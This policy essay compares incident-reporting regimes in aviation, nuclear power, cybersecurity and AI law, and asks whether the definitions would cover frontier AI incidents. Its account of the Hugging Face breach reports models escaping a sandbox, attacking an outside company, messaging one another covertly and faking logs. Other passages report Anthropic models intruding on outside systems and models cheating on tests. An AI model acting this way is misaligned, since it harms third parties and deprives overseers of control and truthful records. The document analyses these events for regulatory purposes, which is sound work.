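Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard for voluntary reporting. It has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source had. However, the number of reports about a type of error is a poor measure of how common that error is, because people choose whether to file and the waiver especially encourages reports of broken rules.

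ASRS is also one of many reporting channels. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programs for different groups of aviation workers. They cite an estimate that the FAA's systems together capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most of those reports come through one central system, but air traffic staff supply 7% and add details to another 7%.

The Federal Railroad Administration tried to copy ASRS and also had NASA run its version. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and that some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. A neutral host and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to get most railroads to join. The FAA had involved the industry early in designing ASRS, which may explain part of the difference.

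### Nuclear power's tiers of urgency

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the companies that operate nuclear reactors in the United States and requires them to report certain events. One of its rules, 10 CFR 50.72, sorts these events by how soon the plant must telephone the agency's operations center. The current tiers date from amendments the NRC adopted in 2000.

| Deadline | Examples of events |
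|---|---|
| Immediately after telling state or local authorities, and within 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency |
| 1 hour | Staff depart from the license's technical rules in order to protect the public |
| 4 hours | The technical rules force a shutdown; the reactor's protection system stops a running reactor unexpectedly; the plant plans a news release about a safety matter |
| 8 hours | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded; a fault could have prevented a safety system from working |
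| 60 days, in writing | Most of the events above, and some less urgent ones |

A separate section, 10 CFR 50.73, covers the written report, in which the plant describes the sequence of events, the cause, the possible consequences for safety, the corrective actions and any earlier similar events at the same plant. The telephone call lets the NRC respond to the event, and the NRC and other plants can later learn from the written report. Because the two are separate, the plant can call before it understands the cause.

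The rules cover faults as well as accidents. A plant's operator must report a backup pump that would have failed in an emergency, even if no emergency occurred. Instruments also record many of the events that must be reported, such as an automatic shutdown, so the operator would struggle to claim not to have noticed them.

The NRC publishes both kinds of report and names the plant. It can get candid reports without offering anonymity because each operator depends on its license and the agency stations its own inspectors at the plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs three further systems for sharing lessons between countries, which cover power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

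### Cyber incidents and the unfinished federal rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in March 2022, requires organizations in sectors such as energy, water, finance and health care to report cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). An organization must report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and CISA may not set an earlier deadline. An organization that pays a ransom after a ransomware attack must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too small to be reportable on its own. The organization must then send updates whenever it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA that the incident is over.

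These deadlines are short because the reports are mainly meant to warn others. CISA must check each report immediately for links to a continuing threat and send other potential victims technical warnings that do not identify who made the report. It must also pass reports to the relevant federal agencies within 24 hours.

The law protects organizations that report. Under the U.S. Code, federal, state and local governments generally may not regulate an organization using information they obtained solely from its report. The report is exempt from public-records laws, and nobody can use it as evidence in court, but the police may use it to pursue the attackers. An organization that fails to report loses this protection. CISA can request the information and then issue a subpoena, and it may give whatever it obtains by subpoena to regulators or prosecutors for use against the organization.

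None of these duties applies yet, because the statute leaves their starting dates to a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing it. The final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. White House reviews of this kind can take up to 90 days (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*), so this one could last until the end of December.

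The definition of a reportable incident is also unsettled. The statute sets a minimum that includes a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in a computer system, meaning that someone has read, altered or blocked access to data on a significant scale. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* excludes near misses, which are events that imminently threatened a system but did not jeopardize it.

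CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), lists four kinds of reportable incident. The first is the loss just described. The others are a serious impact on the safety of operations, a disruption of business, and unauthorized access through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider. Incidents of the first three kinds are reportable regardless of their cause.

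At town halls in June 2026, several participants argued that this definition would swamp CISA with trivial reports. CISA asked them for alternative wording but promised no changes. In 2024, it had written that it worried more about receiving too few reports than too many. It said that it needs many reports to distinguish a coordinated campaign from isolated attacks, and that software can help sort them. That argument is stronger for cyberattacks, which often reuse the same methods against many victims, than it would be for harms with little in common. The wording CISA eventually chose is not public, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October 2026 post by the law firm Wiley Rein.

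Another dispute is about duplicate reporting. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal cyber reporting requirements across 22 agencies. CIRCIA would excuse an organization that already reports similar information to another agency on a similar schedule, but the proposed rule named no existing requirement that qualified. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing ones, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

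CIRCIA requires the victim of an attack to report it. If its rule had been in force in July 2026 and had covered Hugging Face, Hugging Face might have had to report the break-in by OpenAI's models. OpenAI would have had no duty to report as the source of the attack. A victim can describe what an intruder took but may not know that the intruder was an AI model, or why the model broke in. An AI reporting law is needed partly to get this information from the developer.

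### Wei and Heim's nine industries

Wei and Heim's study, from the research organizations RAND and GovAI, is the most systematic attempt to apply such regimes to AI. They chose nine American industries with well-established reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They used the literature on these industries and on AI governance to derive seven dimensions along which reporting systems differ. They then classified selected systems from each industry and looked for common or successful practices. The last two columns below apply their dimensions to ASRS and to the incident reports that California's SB 53 requires.

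| Dimension | Options | ASRS | SB 53 incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mixed |
| Who files and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims, other outsiders, governments | Aviation workers to NASA | Developers and the public to Cal OES |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Mainly safety | Safety and some security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly events without harm | Mostly harm |
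| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then stripped of names | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and public disclosure | Sharing within government |

In the fourth dimension, a hazard is a flaw in the system, such as a model's tendency to ignore a restriction. It becomes a situation once the model operates where the flaw could cause harm, for example with access to a company's files. If the model then deletes the wrong files but a backup saves them, the event is a near miss.

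Wei and Heim's main lesson is that a government may need separate systems for learning and accountability, since few systems achieve both. An agency without regulatory powers can win trust more easily, while a regulator can order changes. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that would make their own work look bad.

Vague or narrow reporting triggers also make it easier for companies to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of state laws on data breaches. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even if the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Kesari also found that requiring companies to notify state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, perhaps because it deterred careless practices. This is some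 of the firmest evidence in the study, and it supports reporting as a means of accountability more than as a means of learning.

Wei and Heim also recommend voluntary channels alongside mandatory ones, because serious harms are rare and much of the useful information concerns smaller problems. Legal protection appears to encourage reporting. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. However, people may not act as they say they will in a survey, and a protected channel can still fail, as happened in the rail system.

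The study is more useful as a guide to the available choices than as proof that any of them works. Wei and Heim selected industries that already had robust reporting, so they cannot compare these industries with similar ones that lacked it. They did not weigh costs against benefits, and they excluded attacks by outsiders on AI systems, such as the theft of model weights. They also doubt that the Aviation Safety Reporting System is the right model for AI incident reporting.

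### What carries over to frontier AI

ASRS benefits from the large number of similar flights. If crews from ten airlines misread the same runway sign, NASA can see a pattern, and each pilot is hard to identify among many thousands. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a report detailed enough to be useful would often reveal which company, and perhaps which team, it came from, even after NASA-style editing. Confidentiality would have to depend on restricting who can read the report.

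The waiver is also hard to copy. Pilots value it because the FAA can suspend their licenses, but AI researchers do not need a license. They are more likely to fear being fired or sued by their employer for revealing secrets, which a regulator's waiver would not prevent. Wei and Heim add that competition makes AI companies reluctant to share information, and that labor unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programs, barely exist in the AI industry. They also warn that if an AI regulator were as close to AI companies as the FAA is to airlines, the result could be regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees.

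Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, so a lesson about one is useful for a long time. AI developers often replace a model within months. An NRC-style report that arrived after 60 days might describe a model that few people still used. The report would be more useful if it also covered things likely to outlast the model, such as how the company trained it, what access it had and why monitoring failed. Because there are few AI developers, though, an agency could warn all of them in an afternoon.

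A harder problem is that AI failures can go unnoticed. A flight crew knows when an engine has stopped, but a model may carry out millions of tasks that no person reads, and some failures look like success. A reporting deadline like CIRCIA's or SB 53's never starts if the developer misses the failure. Nuclear plants partly avoid this problem because many of their reporting triggers are events that instruments record. An AI law could similarly require a report whenever an automated monitor shuts a model down for a listed reason, or whenever a model reaches the internet from a supposedly sealed test environment. A company could then reduce its reports by making its monitor less sensitive, so someone outside the company would have to check it.

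Nuclear power looks more like frontier AI than aviation does, because its operators are few, large and easy to identify. AI regulators could easily adopt its system of a quick call followed by a written report, and CIRCIA's updates follow the same idea. But the NRC can rely on licenses and resident inspectors to keep operators honest, whereas California, New York and Illinois do not require a license to train a frontier model. Without similar controls, a regulator would be much less likely to discover a missing report.

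Frontier AI also lacks an independent investigator like the NTSB. A new body would need access to models, logs and staff, as well as people able to interpret the evidence. The NTSB invites companies to take part in its investigations, but an AI investigator could not simply copy this practice, because the outsiders best able to help might be the developer's direct competitors. It would need a way to use their expertise without showing them the developer's trade secrets.

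## What counts as a reportable AI incident

Aviation and nuclear regulators list the events that must be reported, such as a fire in flight or an automatic reactor shutdown, many of which need not hurt anyone. Lawmakers have mostly defined a reportable AI incident by the harm it does. That approach can miss serious incidents, as became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems without, as far as anyone knows, injuring anyone.

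### Four branches in state law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text of SB 53, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
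4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI.

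The first three branches require actual harm, but in different amounts. Weight theft or loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person. The second branch requires a catastrophic risk to have materialized, which on the ordinary reading happens only once a single incident has killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or done over $1 billion in property damage.

The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

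The fourth branch of SB 53's definition can apply even if no one is hurt, but only if all of its conditions are met. SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques" or "loss of control".

SB 53's whistleblower chapter contains a second definition, under which weight theft counts even if the only harm is property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not affect what developers must report.

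The bill covered more incidents two months before Governor Newsom signed it. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, describes a draft that made any theft of model weights reportable. The draft also covered loss of control that damaged someone's rights in money or property, and deception whether or not it demonstrated a higher catastrophic risk.

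In its September analysis of the amended bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the new harm requirement among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported it.

### Federal, European and OECD definitions

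The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill of July 2026, keeps the four branches but drops the injury requirement from weight theft and loss of control. Like SB 53, it does not define loss of control. The omission matters more in the federal bill because California's injury requirement excludes trivial cases. Without that requirement, "loss of control" could cover both a model that ignores an instruction and deletes a file and one that copies itself to a stranger's server.

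The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". This is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models and makers of high-risk systems both have reporting duties based on this definition. It covers many more kinds of harm than the state laws and sets no minimum number of victims, but in most cases it still applies only after harm has happened. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, treat the rights category as a partial exception, presumably because a company can breach an obligation before anyone suffers from it.

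Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that a model led to, including cyberattacks and the copying of weights by outsiders or by the model itself. The Act's own definition does not list such breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, so they have committed to reporting these breaches even if a court might find that the Act alone did not require it.

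In 2024 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, published definitions to help governments count AI incidents and hazards consistently. The definitions impose no duties on companies. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and it need not be serious. An AI hazard is an event or series of events that could plausibly lead to such harm. Wei and Heim use "incident" to cover both, defining it as any event that "did or could have caused harm" to individuals, property or the environment.

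### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access.

The models escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but only inside the sandbox.

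*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) dates the escape to around July 9 and the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. On July 16, Hugging Face announced the breach and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on July 18 or 19, and said publicly on July 21 that the models were its own.

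A later investigation suggests that the trouble began well before July 9. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, access to records from June 26 to July 13, and the two groups published their findings in late August. According to Mission Local (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on tasks by themselves) had discovered a way to leave one another messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. They also faked parts of their activity logs.

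The known harm was modest by comparison. The models entered the production systems of Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test and had to contain and investigate the attack. When OpenAI made its announcement, it was still unclear whether the models had taken customer or partner data. Nobody has reported a physical injury.

A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Even so, most of what the public knows comes from the two companies and from investigators OpenAI chose to admit. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded or its safeguards had worked. California's attorney general has since opened his own investigation.

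### Was the breach reportable?

The table applies each definition to the breach. The FRONTIER Act is only a bill, and the OECD's terms create no duty to report, so their rows show what a law with the same wording would have covered.

| Definition | Branch | Did the breach qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (also New York and Illinois) | Weight theft causing death or injury | No | No known theft of frontier model weights and no known injury |
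| SB 53 | Harm from a materialized catastrophic risk | No | Harm far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| SB 53 | Loss of control causing death or injury | No | No known injury |
| SB 53 | Deception demonstrating higher catastrophic risk | Disputed | Faked logs suggest deception; the increase in catastrophic risk is hard to show |
| FRONTIER Act | Weight theft | No | No known theft of frontier model weights |
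| FRONTIER Act | Harm from a materialized catastrophic risk | No | Harm far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act | Loss of control | Probably | The models left the sandbox and attacked an outside company, but the bill does not define the term |
| FRONTIER Act | Deception demonstrating higher catastrophic risk | Disputed | Same wording problem as in SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health | No | No known injury |
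| EU AI Act | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not | Hugging Face contained the attack |
| EU AI Act | Breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Unclear | Depends partly on whether the models took personal data |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to property or the environment | Probably not | Little known damage |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Probably | The models carried out a cyberattack on a company's production systems |
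| OECD | Incident | Probably | Some harm to Hugging Face |
| OECD | Hazard | Yes | The same conduct could plausibly have done much more harm |

Under state law, whether the incident is reportable depends on the fourth branch. Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions in July and found each uncertain. They could not tell whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had used every available means to solve the task, because nobody had said whether the models tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs, which became public a month later, make deception much easier to argue.

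SB 53's exception for evaluations probably does not apply to OpenAI's test, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes tests of that kind. The statute excludes deception only if the evaluation was designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The first three branches of the definition have no exception for evaluations.

The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. The breach arguably met it, because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk names unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control, and the models did both. But nobody has shown how this breach made 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage materially more likely. Arnold and Llerena add that most improvements in a model's capabilities raise the potential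 consequences of its actions, so a loose reading of this condition would cover a great deal. The condition is ambiguous enough that a careful lawyer could advise OpenAI either way, which is a flaw in a reporting trigger.

California officials took the narrower view. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Covino and colleagues also thought it probably fell below the state thresholds. But Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their finding about the logs. In December, the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, still said it was unclear whether the breach had been reportable.

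The breach would probably have been reportable under the July 2025 draft of SB 53. That draft did not require an increased catastrophic risk, so the faked logs might have been enough for the deception branch, and Hugging Face's losses might have satisfied the loss-of-control branch. The amendments that the legislature made to satisfy the bill's opponents therefore seem to have put the breach outside the reporting requirement. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would also have covered the breach.

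### Facts that a report is meant to supply

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer must work out whether its model was deceptive, and what the episode implies about catastrophic risk, before it can know whether an incident falls under the fourth branch. Officials would want a report to help them answer those same questions. If the developer is unsure and decides that the law does not apply, officials never see the evidence. SB 53 also requires the report to explain why the incident qualifies, so the developer must reach a legal conclusion before filing.

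Product-safety rules avoid this by letting a manufacturer report a suspected defect while denying that the product is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act is partly similar, since its duty begins when a developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. But the developer must still believe that the event fits one of the four branches.

Every trigger depends on knowing some facts about the event, so the argument is more persuasive as a claim about which facts to use. A developer may learn within days that its model entered a system without permission. It may need months to decide whether the model was deceptive, and it may never be able to say how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe. A trigger based on the unauthorized entry would require a report while those other questions were still uncertain.

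OpenAI disclosed this breach itself, which may suggest that little was lost, but Hugging Face had gone public five days earlier, so OpenAI did not face the usual choice between disclosure and silence. In a more troubling case described by Mission Local, autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May, and Reuters linked OpenAI to the incident in early autumn. OpenAI had not disclosed it, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover it.

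### Anthropic's intrusions and a chatbot's medical advice

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued the task. In one case, a model put malicious software in a public repository.

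These intrusions fit the state definition even less well than OpenAI's. No injury has come to light, which rules out the first and third branches, and the harm was far from catastrophic. Anthropic judged the models' behavior reckless but found no attempt at concealment, so the deception branch is unlikely to apply either. It is odd that a model can attack a stranger's computers without creating a duty to report as long as it doesn't deceive its developer, since that makes no difference to the computers' owner.

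It is less clear whether the FRONTIER Act's loss-of-control branch applies. Anthropic could argue that its models were doing the assigned task and that its own staff had made the mistake about where the task was being carried out. An official could answer that a developer whose models are attacking strangers without its knowledge is not in control of them. Under the EU Code, each intrusion would be reportable if the breach was serious. All four intrusions would be hazards under the OECD's definition, and any that cost the victims money would be incidents.

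An ordinary consumer harm gives nearly the opposite result. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take a dangerous combination of medicines, and the user does so and dies. None of SB 53's branches applies. Nobody stole weights, the model did not deceive its developer, and answering a question badly is hard to describe as loss of control. The second branch would not apply even if the same advice killed 60 people in 60 conversations, because these would not be a single incident and bad medical advice is not among the three kinds of conduct the statute lists. The FRONTIER Act would not cover the death either.

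Under the EU definition, the death would be a serious incident if the advice had directly or indirectly led to it. The OECD would call the case an incident, or a hazard if the user had ignored the advice. Legislators left the gap in the American laws deliberately, because they were writing about catastrophes and left other injuries to product liability law and the regulators of particular industries. Still, someone who hears that California requires AI companies to report "critical safety incidents" might reasonably expect these to include a death.

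### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues, who assess the law as it stood in April 2026, test criteria of this kind on real events. They started with 27 possible considerations, drawn from AI rules and from fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria arranged as a flowchart. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders and whether it was irreversible. Theft of model weights, loss of developer control or help with mass-casualty weapons leads to escalation even without confirmed harm.

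They then applied the flowchart to ten incidents and asked at which step each would have raised an alarm, and on what evidence. They also varied the facts to see when the answer changed. Five incidents were classified as "escalate", meaning they needed international coordination. Two were "alerts", which called for sharing information, and the other three were discarded.

The flowchart worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause. It marked for immediate escalation a cyber-espionage campaign in which hackers linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude. As worded, SB 53 would probably not have required a report on that incident, because the campaign caused no known injury and Claude did not deceive Anthropic.

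Harm that accumulates was harder to rate. Users of the chatbot Grok generated sexualized images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might get a middling severity score, and the problem looked severe only when the researchers grouped the images. The same was true of psychological harm among chatbot users. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Neither case reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm, so the decision to escalate depended on treating each as a cluster.

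The paper identifies four features of current rules that cause regulators to miss incidents:

- **Waiting for harm.** A developer may see someone copy its weights but have no means of learning what happens next. The World Health Organization's rules avoid this problem for a few diseases. Governments must report a single case of smallpox, for example, without waiting for an outbreak.
- **Counting each event separately.** SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and does not add up related ones. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance require firms to combine incidents that have the same root cause.
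- **Thresholds that nobody can test.** To apply the AI Act's category on fundamental rights, a developer would have to identify all the relevant obligations and work out what a breach of each would look like in its own data. SB 53's numbers are easy to test but leave out events of moderate severity.
- **Looking for events when the harm is continuous.** Psychological dependence on a chatbot has no date on which it happened. The paper proposes measuring how common such harms normally are and requiring a report if the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses.

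The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which might have allowed the state to treat a connected series of events as one. The final law refers only to a "single incident".

These results are only suggestive, because ten incidents are a small sample and the researchers concede that other assessors might have judged them differently. They tested their own criteria for when countries should coordinate, not the wording of SB 53 or the AI Act. Their quotation on weight theft comes from SB 53's whistleblower chapter, and the definition that developers must follow is slightly narrower than the one they criticize.

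If a definition requires both a dangerous event and a resulting harm, there may be nobody who can recognize a reportable incident, because the developer usually sees only the event and outsiders see only the harm. The Hugging Face breach was unusual because the victim was an AI company that noticed the attack and disclosed it publicly.

### The case for a narrow definition

Defenders of a narrow definition can argue first that a company risking a penalty of up to $1 million should be able to tell in advance what it has to report. Gomez and colleagues accept that SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion provide clear trigger points. The EU's rights category lacks such clear trigger points.

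The fourth branch of SB 53 is both narrow and unclear, and it is the only one likely to apply before a disaster. Aviation's list of serious incidents shows that a definition can be both broad and clear. Covino and colleagues suggest that Congress ask AI companies how often in the past year their models have, for example, left a sandbox, entered a system without permission, obtained credentials that nobody issued to them, disabled monitoring, or changed their own permissions. With little rewording, these questions could become a list of reportable events. Many of the events would leave traces in a computer log, and companies could recognize all of them without a theory about catastrophic risk.

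A second argument concerns cost. In 2025, OpenAI told Newsom that large firms could afford to comply with state rules but that "early-stage teams often cannot". A year later, critics made the same argument against OpenAI. Darren Kimura, head of the AI company AI Squared, said that stricter rules could protect established developers from smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

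Filing a report is easy, since California requires little more than a date, an explanation and a short description. Monitoring models closely enough to notice an incident takes much more work. OpenAI said that its new safeguards for training and testing had required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. Objections to the burden of reporting therefore apply mainly to a law that requires monitoring, and less to one that only widens the list of events a developer must report once it knows about them. Few small companies can afford to train a model above SB 53's computing threshold in any case.

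The concern about noise is harder to answer. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover all security incidents at AI companies. Models often misbehave in small ways. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a picture of a fake version. If each of these episodes counted as loss of control, Cal OES would receive many reports about cheating and might overlook a report of a break-in.

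Arnold and Llerena reply that the breadth of a definition should depend on how much work each report requires. Lawmakers can require a short notice for many kinds of event and keep the narrow categories for more demanding duties. They suggest that developers could report less urgent events periodically, in anonymized batches. They would also let an agency revise the list, so that it could drop a type of event once it was well understood.

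The paper's proposal for what to include is less convincing. It would base reporting on whether information is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, for instance because it is unexpected or reveals a security failure. A developer could avoid reporting an unexpected event by saying that it had expected it. A test of whether a model entered someone else's computer without permission would leave less room for argument. That test would have covered OpenAI's breach and Anthropic's four intrusions, but not the fake web app. It would also miss a dangerous failure that stayed inside the developer's own network, so the list would need other entries.

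An overly broad definition is also easier to correct than an overly narrow one. If the definition is too broad, officials waste time on trivial reports, but they can see this happening and narrow it. If it is too narrow, they receive nothing and cannot tell whether there was anything to report. Bauer-Kahan made a similar complaint at the August hearing, when she said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because an overly narrow definition is hard to detect, there is reason to start somewhat too broad, at least while there are only a handful of frontier developers, although an agency with very few technical staff might disagree.

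### California revisits its definition

OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it a month after disclosing the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its August 21 post called for developers to monitor new models during training and testing for potentially serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or gaining access to confidential information. Those examples describe what the models did to Hugging Face, and neither requires anyone to be injured. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the proposal might also help OpenAI reassure regulators and investors, which is probably true but does not make the examples any worse.

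In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California would need to ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents. The same month, Newsom's administration sent the legislature dozens of recommendations on AI safety. Only the legislature can widen the statutory definition, so these steps could not do so by themselves.

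Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Bill 1, introduced on December 7, would lower the law's threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Wiener also supports amending the law. Legislators can take up the bill when they return in January.

The lower threshold would matter most for the deception branch. That branch refers to catastrophic risk, so a developer would have to consider whether its model's deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of a single death or serious injury. Many more incidents would qualify, possibly including the Hugging Face breach. The breach would still fall outside the second branch, which would continue to require that harm had happened.

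The requirement to disclose loss-of-control incidents would cover the breach more directly if the legislature defines the phrase. In 2026, companies disclosed dozens of incidents that the press described as loss of control, ranging from the attack on Hugging Face to cases like Anthropic's, in which a company accidentally gave its models internet access. Without a definition, developers would have to decide for themselves which of these to report. They would also have to follow different rules in different states, since New York and Illinois copied California's original wording.

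## Reporting dangerous capabilities and near misses

Assembly Bill 1 would make more incidents reportable in California, but developers would still have to report only after something had gone wrong. A law could also require them to report near misses and dangerous capabilities, meaning things a model can do that would help someone cause serious harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares jurisdictions, assesses separately whether their reporting rules cover near misses and early signs of major risks.

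### The case for reporting before harm

Reporting a danger before it causes harm gives officials a chance to prevent that harm. Because catastrophes are rare, near misses also give officials more cases to learn from. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once.

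Older regimes already require reports of near misses. Device manufacturers must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes a nuclear operator that notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2024 because a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor core would melt. Laboratories that follow the National Institutes of Health's rules on genetic engineering must report any organism's escape from containment within 24 hours, even if nobody came close to falling ill. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the Basel II banking rules also treat near-miss data as part of managing risk.

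These precedents support reporting near misses more strongly than reporting capabilities. Failed containment is a fault, and engineers know what kind of accident it could make worse. A model's skill at finding security flaws is as useful to defenders as to attackers, so an official who hears about it cannot simply order a repair. The report is useful only if the government can respond in another way, such as by testing the model or warning the people whose systems are at risk. A detailed account of how a model helps someone make a weapon would also be dangerous if it leaked.

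### Seven kinds of reportable activity

The AI Incident Reporting Act, Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill in the U.S. House, would have the Secretary of Commerce designate which models and developers it covers. Those developers would have to report seven kinds of activity.

| Category | What the developer must report | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| A. Model behavior | Signs that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access | Excludes some behavior in tests |
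| B. Model weights | Unauthorized access, theft, or a model's own attempt to copy weights out | An attempted theft must have had a credible prospect of success |
| C. Cyberattack capabilities | Capabilities that could materially enable or accelerate attacks on important software or infrastructure | Must be able to pose serious risks to national security or public safety |
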